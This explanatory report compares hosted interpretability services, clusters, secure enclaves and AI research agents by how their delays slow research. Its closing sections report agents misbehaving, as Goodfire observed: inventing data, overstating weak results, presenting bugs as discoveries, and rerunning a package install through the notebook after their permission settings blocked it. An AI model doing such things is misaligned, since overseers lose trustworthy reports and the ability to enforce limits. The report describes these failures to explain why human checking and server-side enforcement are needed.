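The team selected applicants partly for their motivation and turned some away because the server couldn't run their experiments. Participants who gave up on the service were probably also less likely to fill in the questionnaire. Researchers whose work suited the service badly are therefore underrepresented among the participants, and probably even more so among the respondents.

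### Time saved compared with what?

A researcher who says a service saved 20% of their time might be comparing it with their own GPU, a university cluster, or a rented machine. They might mean 20% of the whole project or 20% of the time they spent on experiments. The published results don't separate these cases. The estimates also come from memory, since nobody timed the same work with and without the service.

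A hosted service can shorten a project even if it makes each iteration longer. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours getting a large model to run on a cluster, then 30 hours on 360 five-minute iterations. A hosted service removes the setup but adds 30 seconds to each iteration, so the project takes 33 hours instead of 40, or 17.5% less time. This researcher would belong to the largest group in the survey, even though each iteration took 10% longer.

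Avoiding setup explains the savings less well for the models that participants used most, GPT-2 small and the 8B model. They used the 70B model only occasionally. GPT-2 small needs about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16-bit precision and runs on an ordinary laptop. It is almost the same size as OPT 125M, the smallest model that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed, and OPT 125M ran far more slowly through NDIF than on a cluster node. Participants with any GPU of their own would probably have got their GPT-2 results sooner without the service.

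They may have used it anyway to test code on a small model before moving to a larger one, as NDIF recommends, or to work through the tutorials. The time they saved might have come from the NNsight library rather than the remote server. Many of them preferred NNsight to TransformerLens, partly because it fits well into ordinary PyTorch code, an advantage it also has on a laptop.

### Slow downloads and interrupted runs

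Some participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and runs were sometimes interrupted. These problems are consistent with the good ratings, because the two published averages cover onboarding, ease of use and intuitiveness rather than speed. Users who need the 70B model and have no access to five large GPUs may also be glad to get a result after half an hour, since they couldn't get one otherwise.

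The complaints don't show how common the long downloads were. A likely cause is work that needs activations from many thousands of prompts, such as training a sparse autoencoder. Participants wanted to do this training on the server, but it wasn't supported, so they had to download the activations. Server-side reduction works much better for patching and the logit lens than for training a new network.

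The interruptions may have affected the larger models most. Heithoff and colleagues found that models spread over several GPUs, as both DeepSeek models were, sometimes crashed. GPT-2 small ran on a single GPU, which might be another reason people used it so much.

The team plotted errors over time and judged the rate acceptable for a pilot at a small university. It also reports that the server processed "the majority" of requests successfully, which could mean that 10% failed or that 40% did. By the earlier formula, a researcher needs 1.1 requests per usable result if 10% fail and 1.7 if 40% fail.

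None of the published complaints are about long queues. With 16 users and mostly small models, long queues may have been rare. But some participants reported that models froze, and waiting behind a long job would look much the same to a user. Telling the two apart would require the server's logs, which the team collected.

Participants' requests give a more specific picture of where they lost time than their estimates do:

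- They asked for automatic retries after connection failures and for compressed outputs, a feature that NNsight has since added.
- They wanted to know how much GPU memory their requests used, which would help them avoid out-of-memory errors.
- They wanted to switch between models in the middle of a sitting to compare them. On a server with all eight GPUs occupied, this meant asking the team to replace a model.
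- They asked for ready-made functions, such as one that extracts activations, and for a way to chain steps in one task.

NNsight's sessions can already chain steps, so the documentation, rather than the server, may have caused some of the delay. Participants also asked for clearer examples.

NDIF announced on-demand deployment as a way to load any model from Hugging Face onto its servers, which would partly meet the request for model switching. It should help most with checkpoints, since a researcher may want dozens that nobody else uses, but each one has to load before the first experiment on it can run.

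### What NDIF's users could run

NDIF is much larger than the European pilot, but its public figures measure how widely people use it, not how quickly they work. A June 2026 copy of NDIF's home page reports more than 110 published papers and over 1,200 Discord members. The paper count includes work that used either NDIF or NNsight, so some of it probably ran entirely on researchers' own machines. The count leaves out projects that people abandoned because the service was too slow or lacked the right model.

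When NDIF looked for researchers to test its hosted copy of Llama 3.1 405B in December 2024, it promised they wouldn't have to worry about "distributed systems, job scheduling, or GPU resources". The promise is about setup, and a group that uses the service saves the days or weeks it would need to get such a model running, however long each iteration then takes.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) investigates how a model tracks the beliefs of characters in a story, including false ones. Its main experiments use Llama 3 70B. The researchers then repeated the patching experiments through NDIF on Llama 3.1 405B and on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from another developer, with 80 examples per experiment. Both models appeared to use the same mechanism as Llama 3 70B.

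The team used NDIF to check whether its finding held in a model nearly six times as large. David Bau, NDIF's director, co-wrote the paper, so the team had unusually good access to help. A group without that connection might have found the work harder.

The researchers did not run experiments that patch only a subspace of an activation, meaning some of the information it contains, on either model because of "computational constraints". The size of the 405B model can't be the whole explanation, since the 14B model fits on one GPU. Finding the right subspace usually involves training, with many runs for each place in the model, which takes far more computing than copying a whole activation once.

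The paper doesn't report how long the requests took or how many failed. This is normal, because a methods section describes the experiments that ended up in the paper, not the time spent developing them. Papers that used NDIF can therefore show that a study was possible, but they rarely show whether the researchers tried fewer ideas than they would have on their own machine.

### Renting a machine instead

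Researchers can rent GPUs by the hour instead of using a hosted interpretability service. In the LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, an independent researcher describes trying this with the same 405-billion-parameter model. The goal was to test whether Llama can detect a concept that an experimenter has added to its activations, as the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey had reported for some Claude models.

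The researcher rented a machine with eight H100s. At 16-bit precision the model doesn't fit in their combined 640 GB of memory, so the researcher ran it at 8-bit. The main test covered two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, for a total of 400 trials. Llama didn't meet Lindsey's criteria in any of them. Further runs at other layers and strengths didn't change this.

The rented machine let the researcher choose layers and strengths freely, without a shared queue, but each hour cost money. The researcher tested only two concepts because the budget was limited, and lists this and the reduced precision among the reasons the negative result might be wrong. The post reports no more about the speed of iteration than the belief-tracking paper does. Both projects had to leave something out because of limited computing, not the delay before each result.

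### Waiting times on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up the features that sparse autoencoders have found in a model, see which texts activate them, and test them in the browser. Its published speed figures come from its operators and describe the service rather than what its users got done.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) explains why the site stores the results of searches and steering experiments, in which a user strengthens or weakens a feature to see how the model's output changes. A stored result appears immediately when someone reopens or shares the page, whereas recomputing it would take about ten more seconds, "and much longer if our GPUs are occupied".

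Ten seconds is within the range of delays at which students in Zgraggen and colleagues' study explored less. Neuronpedia's users also click through results, so the finding applies better to them than to people writing code in a notebook. Stored results remove the wait only for questions that someone has already asked, so a user exploring a new prompt has to wait each time.

In June 2025 the site added attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features influence each other and its next word. According to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025), a user types a prompt, clicks a button and gets a graph a few seconds later. This worked for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by then.

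Lin also reports that the site's API received a record 100,000 requests in one day. If each had needed ten seconds of GPU time, they would have kept about 12 GPUs busy all day, but most probably just fetched stored data, such as the description of a feature. Like the 700 daily requests in the European pilot, this figure shows that people use the service but not how many questions they answered with it.

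Neuronpedia limits how many requests programs can send. Researchers who need more can email the team, which raises the limit free of charge for an agreed period. Those who need all the data for a particular sparse autoencoder can download it if an export exists, and otherwise request one. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* estimates that fulfilling a request usually takes up to 48 hours. Researchers wait only once for an export and can then analyse the data locally with no round trips.

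The ten-second figure is from January 2025 and may be out of date. Lin wrote in August 2026 that the site's new software, interp-engine, allows it to raise its limits and host larger models. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and 4 terabytes of data in March 2025, so a group with its own GPUs can run a private copy instead of using the shared server.

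### When a service closes

Goodfire's Ember offered similar tools to programmers. Goodfire launched it in December 2024 and called it the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability. Users could find features in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and strengthen or weaken them without running either model. Goodfire named Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten among its early users. It described what such partners did with Ember, such as improving a model's results on safety benchmarks, but did not report whether they worked faster.

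Goodfire's Ember is no longer a sensible choice for new work. According to AI Engineer, which runs a conference where Goodfire had demonstrated Ember, Goodfire deprecated the demo and the API in February 2026.

Researchers whose notebooks depend on such a service may have to rebuild them. This can easily take longer than the total time they spent waiting for responses, and measurements of round-trip delay don't include it. At launch, Goodfire planned to publish the sparse autoencoders behind Ember, which would let researchers with enough GPU memory recreate part of their work. An experiment written in NNsight is easier to recover because the same code can run on another machine, if the researcher has a large enough one.

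Goodfire now sells Silico, a platform for studying and training models that includes an AI agent for planning and running experiments. Access is by request, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, gives the price as $1,000 per user per month for business customers. NDIF and Neuronpedia remain free, which probably matters more to a university group than a few seconds' difference in response time.

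## Accounts from research groups: dedicated servers, clusters, enclaves and AI agents

Users of a hosted service usually wait briefly on every request and sometimes much longer. Research groups that access models in other ways wait at other points in their work, and some wait for a person instead of a machine.

| Arrangement | What people wait for | How often | Who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server | The model to load | Once per launch | Whoever launches the server |
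| Batch cluster | A free machine, then the model to load | Once per reservation | The researcher, or every user if the job runs a shared service |
| Secure enclave | Approval of code or results | Never, sometimes or on every request, depending on the owner's rules | The researcher |
| AI agents | Each run, then a person's check | Every experiment, then every finding | The agents during runs, and anyone who needs a checked result |

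### Anthropic's Garçon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the AI company Anthropic gave its interpretability researchers access to models too large for one machine. The account is nearly five years old, so it is evidence of what worked then, and Anthropic may now use something else.

A researcher launches a server by giving it a name and the location of the model's weights. The software works out the number of GPUs. The researcher then connects from a notebook for interactive work, or from a script for automated analyses. This example, adapted from the document, launches a server from a notebook and measures the size of some activations:

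```python
rmodel = garcon.launch_and_connect("path-to-model")
tokens = rmodel.encode("Hello, world")

def save_size(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.size = tensor[0, -1].norm()

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.4.mlp.post_activation"]
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(save_size)])
sizes = rmodel.recordings()
```

A probe point is a named place in the model. The function `save_size` is sent to the server, where it receives the activations at that point and stores one number in `save_ctx`. The last line of code retrieves that number. If a probe function returns new values, they replace the activations, so researchers can also use probes to intervene on the model. Elhage and colleagues call the interface somewhat unwieldy, because a researcher has to create a probe, run the model and retrieve the result in separate steps.

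Running the first line again reconnects to the server that is already running instead of reloading the model. A researcher whose notebook crashes therefore loses the notebook's variables but not the loaded model.

The server also keeps each connection's saved values between runs, which NNsight does only within a session. Elhage and colleagues used this to find the text that activates each neuron most strongly. For each neuron, the server keeps a list of the ten strongest activations so far and updates it as more text passes through the model. For a layer of 32,768 neurons and a million examples of 128 tokens, the activations would take up 8.4 TB at 2 bytes per value and take 39 hours to download at 60 MB/s. The finished lists would take up about 4 MB.

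Anthropic's researchers used Garçon for essentially all their interpretability work, including work on models that would have fit in a notebook. Elhage and colleagues say they did so because the interface was the same for every model and because long-running servers kept popular models loaded, which shortened the "time to first plot". This measure, borrowed from users of the Julia programming language, is the time before a new experiment produces its first result, as distinct from the round-trip delay on every experiment after that.

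The time saved may have been modest. By the earlier estimate, a 70B model loads in about 53 seconds, so a researcher who starts five experiments a day would save less than five minutes a day. The effect on behaviour could be larger, because participants in the chart experiments gave up low-effort, unplanned actions first when the software was slow, and opening a notebook to check a passing idea is that kind of action.

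The people who built the tool wrote the document, and it contains no timings. The tool's adoption is still fairly good evidence, because researchers with small models had an alternative and other teams at the company also adopted it.

### The cost of a private server

Garçon stores each connection's values separately, so users can share a server instead of launching their own. A researcher who launches a private server pays for GPUs that mostly sit idle.

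Suppose a researcher works for three hours with a 70B model on four GPUs, and each iteration takes five minutes, including a two-second run. The 36 runs take 72 seconds in total. Servers launched from a notebook shut down after an hour without use, so this one occupies the GPUs for four hours (16 GPU-hours) and runs the model for 0.5% of that time. Ten people could share the server and rarely have to wait for each other.

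A limit shorter than one hour would free the GPUs sooner, but researchers would have to reload the model after lunch or a meeting. For a company that trains its own large models, 16 GPU-hours cost little compared with an afternoon of a researcher's time, but a university group with a single node may have to turn someone else away to keep a model loaded.

### A hosted service on a university cluster

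Most university researchers get GPUs from a batch cluster, where a job ends when its reserved time runs out, even if the researcher is still working.

During the European pilot, Heithoff and colleagues tried to run a copy of their service on a cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University (FAU) in Germany. The cluster gave them eight AMD MI300X GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, four times the total memory of their own server and enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision.

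NDIF's software runs in Docker, a program-packaging system that needs administrator rights, which the cluster doesn't give users. The team moved the core parts to Apptainer, which works without those rights, and replaced many of Docker's functions by hand. Most of the code needed only small changes to switch from Nvidia's software to AMD's.

The time limits were harder to get around. Heithoff and colleagues concluded that time-limited allocations are incompatible with a persistent service, which has to be running whenever a request arrives. Fitting their tests into scheduled jobs also made each test take longer. They ran out of time for a full deployment, and they give no figures for the queue or the turnaround.

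If jobs are limited to 24 hours and each new job waits three hours to start, the service is down for three hours out of every 27, or about 11% of the time. Operators could submit the next job early, but if it also started early, they would occupy two sets of GPUs. Users would also have to resend unfinished requests whenever a job ended.

### One researcher on a cluster

A time limit does much less harm to a researcher who works alone and needs the model for an afternoon. With the same 70B model and five-minute iterations, three hours on a reserved node allow about 36 iterations. If the researcher first spends two idle hours in the queue, that makes 36 iterations in five hours, compared with 58 on a hosted service with 8 seconds of overhead per iteration. If the researcher spends those two hours reading papers they had to read anyway, the queue wastes almost no time.

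Not knowing when a job will start is often a bigger problem than the length of the wait. A job that starts at 3 a.m. can still run a script, but it is useless for interactive work. Researchers who can't predict start times therefore have good reason to write scripts that need no decisions while they run.

Researchers can sometimes run the possible next experiments in advance instead of choosing one after each result. If each result could lead to one of five next experiments, a script covering four steps has to run 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 experiments. At two seconds each, this takes about five minutes, and the researcher reads only the four results on the path they would have followed. This works when the options differ by a layer number or a prompt. Like sessions, it fails when a result leads the researcher to an experiment they had not thought of.

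Queue times depend on the site, the type of GPU and the size of the job, so a figure from another university says little about a researcher's own cluster. On clusters that use Slurm, a widely used scheduler, these commands show how long the researcher's past jobs waited and when pending ones should start:

```
sacct -X --starttime=2026-09-01 --format=JobID,ReqTRES%40,Submit,Start
squeue --me --start
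```

The wait is the difference between the `Submit` and `Start` times. Researchers can add it to L in the break-even formula to compare the cluster with a hosted service.

Heithoff and colleagues, the European team, are considering reserved time slots and GPU quotas for each user of their service, which would bring the two arrangements closer together. A researcher with a slot would know when to expect short waits but would have to fit spontaneous ideas into the service's schedule.

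### Approval in a secure enclave

By the earlier estimate, encryption inside a secure enclave barely slows a patching experiment that returns only scores. The owner's procedure for approving code and releasing results affects its pace much more.

Everything that appears in a researcher's notebook outside the enclave, including printed numbers, plots and error messages, has left the enclave. The researcher can work interactively only if the owner lets this output through without a person reading it first.

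OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for research on private data, built its PySyft library around human approval. In the basic workflow, a researcher writes code using mock data with the same structure as the real data, then submits the code to the data's owner. The owner reads it and decides whether to run it. If the owner runs it, the researcher receives the result. For interpretability research, an open model with the same kind of layers could replace the mock data.

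The table shows how much such a procedure could slow a researcher who works 40 hours a week, spends five minutes of their own time on each iteration, and sends one experiment at a time.

| Owner's rule | Wait per iteration | Iterations per week |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits only | A few seconds | Nearly 480 |
| A person checks each result within an hour | 1 hour | 36 |
| A person takes one working day to approve the code and another to release the result | 2 working days | 2 |

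These waits are assumptions, but a realistic change in the rules clearly matters far more than any of the network delays in the NDIF benchmarks. As on a cluster, researchers can save time by putting 20 experiments in one submission or running every foreseeable branch at once.

Failed code is especially wasteful when each submission needs approval. If one submission in three fails, as in the earlier example, the researcher needs 1.5 approvals on average per usable result. The error message may also need approval, because a traceback can contain values from the model.

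Submissions can also queue for the reviewer. If each review takes 20 minutes and researchers send an average of two submissions an hour at random times, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a mean wait of 20 minutes before the review starts. At 2.7 submissions an hour, the mean wait is 90 minutes. A few researchers who each send several small experiments an hour would overload one reviewer.

Automatic limits, like the download cap that Bau proposed, can protect the weights without a reviewer. A limit of 10 KB per result would allow one score per layer and prompt in the earlier batch of 32. Someone who used every result to extract weights from Llama 3.1 405B would need 81 million requests to copy the whole model at 16-bit precision, which would take two and a half years at one request per second.

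A limit on output size doesn't protect an owner who fears that a model without its safeguards could give dangerous instructions, since a few kilobytes of text are enough to do harm. Such an owner could reasonably release small tables of numbers immediately and hold generated text for review. Activation patching would then be nearly as quick as on an open model, but experiments that depend on reading the model's answers would be slow.

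### Experiments run by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the output. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how the company's researchers used such agents for interpretability. They gave their agent, Scribe, code for loading a genomics model and a sparse autoencoder, and asked it to find interesting features in the genome of *E. coli*. The features Scribe found included one for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported.

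The researchers' main lesson was to let agents work in a live notebook. An agent that runs scripts may spend several minutes importing packages and loading a model, hit a trivial error, and have to start over. In a notebook, it can fix one cell and rerun it with the model still in memory. Anthropic's researchers benefited from keeping a model loaded for the same reason.

*Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a LessWrong post on explaining the features of sparse autoencoders, describes an agent that used a fixed set of tools instead, because notebook sessions cost more and are harder to debug. Fixed tools suit this task because explaining a feature follows much the same routine every time: gather the texts that activate it, guess its meaning, write new texts that should and shouldn't activate it, and revise the guess. Notebooks are better suited to open-ended questions, which have no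 such routine.

Each explanation cost between $0.39 and $1.70. At that price, explaining all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, would cost roughly $120,000 to $520,000, so the price matters as well as the delay.

Agents have already helped researchers study neurons on a scale that would be tedious for people. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to separate their meanings. He recommends testing explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". In 2023, Cammarata found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning.

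The increase from 1.7% to 70% doesn't measure how much agents speed up research, because Cammarata's tools and his idea of what a neuron does also changed. He acknowledges that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on the chosen thresholds. Hindustan Times also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks researchers may explain part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the explanation is complete.

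If Cammarata is right, researchers could also skip a step that was slow on hosted services. Participants in the European pilot had to download activations to train sparse autoencoders, which aren't needed when working with a model's own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

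### Many agents on one model

A person can pursue only a few experiments at once, so each round trip delays much of their work. A group that uses AI agents can make up for a slow service by running more agents.

Suppose an agent takes c seconds to read a result and write the next experiment, the run takes S seconds and the overhead adds h seconds. One agent completes an experiment every c + S + h seconds. N agents complete at most N/(c + S + h) experiments per second, until the model is always busy and reaches its limit of 1/S. The table assumes c = 20 and S = 0.5 and ignores queues below that limit.

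| Agents | Experiments per hour, h = 1 s | Experiments per hour, h = 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,674 | 1,263 |
| 50 | 7,200 | 6,316 |
| 100 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

Fourteen agents with an overhead of 8 seconds run slightly more experiments in the same time than ten agents with an overhead of 1 second. With 100 agents, the overhead makes no difference, because the model can't run more than two experiments per second. Only a faster engine, a second copy of the model or larger batches would help. On a shared service, the agents would also delay other people's requests. At an overhead of 1 second, each of the 100 agents would spend about 28 seconds of every cycle in the queue, and a person who sent one request would wait longer than that.

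Some of the work needs almost no round trips. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and compared the results with activations from a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Processing that much text at 20,000 tokens per second takes almost six days. Once the strongest activations are in a database, an agent can look them up without running the model.

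Work that depends on earlier results still needs many round trips in sequence. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write text that makes a neuron fire more strongly than anything in the corpus. An agent improving such a text has to run the model on each draft before writing the next. Forty drafts would take about 14 minutes with 1 second of overhead per draft and 19 minutes with 8 seconds. More agents could try other starting points, but they wouldn't shorten this sequence.

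### Checking what the agents found

Goodfire's researchers came to see human checking as the main limit on how many experiments their agents could usefully run. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly thought that getting agents to run experiments was no longer the bottleneck in 2025.

Suppose ten agents need 40 experiments for each finding, and a person needs ten minutes to check one. In the table above, the agents produce 42 findings per hour with a 1-second overhead and 32 with 8 seconds. The person checks six per hour either way, so a faster connection would only add to the backlog of unchecked findings.

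Goodfire says the backlog of unchecked results does limited damage because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. This is true when the questions are independent. If the next experiment assumes that the last finding was correct, researchers have to check that finding first or risk building on a mistake.

Agents' work needs checking because Goodfire's researchers saw agents sometimes invent data when they couldn't obtain the real dataset, present weak results as promising, or treat a bug as a discovery. The company uses other AI agents as critics, which read the work afterwards or interrupt it while it runs. Goodfire has a commercial interest in research agents and the post gives no error rates, but the post lists these failures, which suggests it isn't only advertising.

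Checking every neuron in GPT-2 XL by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person about five working years, so Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions automatically. They gave each description to a second language model, which predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado is simple to tell apart from one about cooking. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, passages about other US states would be a harder test.

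Automatic checks also require running the model, so some of the waiting is again for GPUs rather than people. A person still has to decide whether the test was a good one, but can do this once for thousands of neurons.

Agents also make strict rules harder to enforce on a service or in an enclave. Goodfire's researchers saw agents fail to install a package because of their permission settings and then run the same command through the notebook. The owner of a secret model would therefore have to enforce its limits on the server rather than rely on the agent's settings. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes per submission could not keep up with ten agents.

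Round-trip delay matters more when a person closely supervises one agent. Goodfire's researchers often worked this way, discussing a result with the agent and letting it run a few cells at a time. Suppose the person thinks for one minute and the agent writes the code in 20 seconds, while a person working alone would need five minutes for both. With the agent, an overhead of 8 seconds takes up 9% of each iteration instead of under 3%. On a busy service with an overhead of 89 seconds, the share rises from 23% to more than half.
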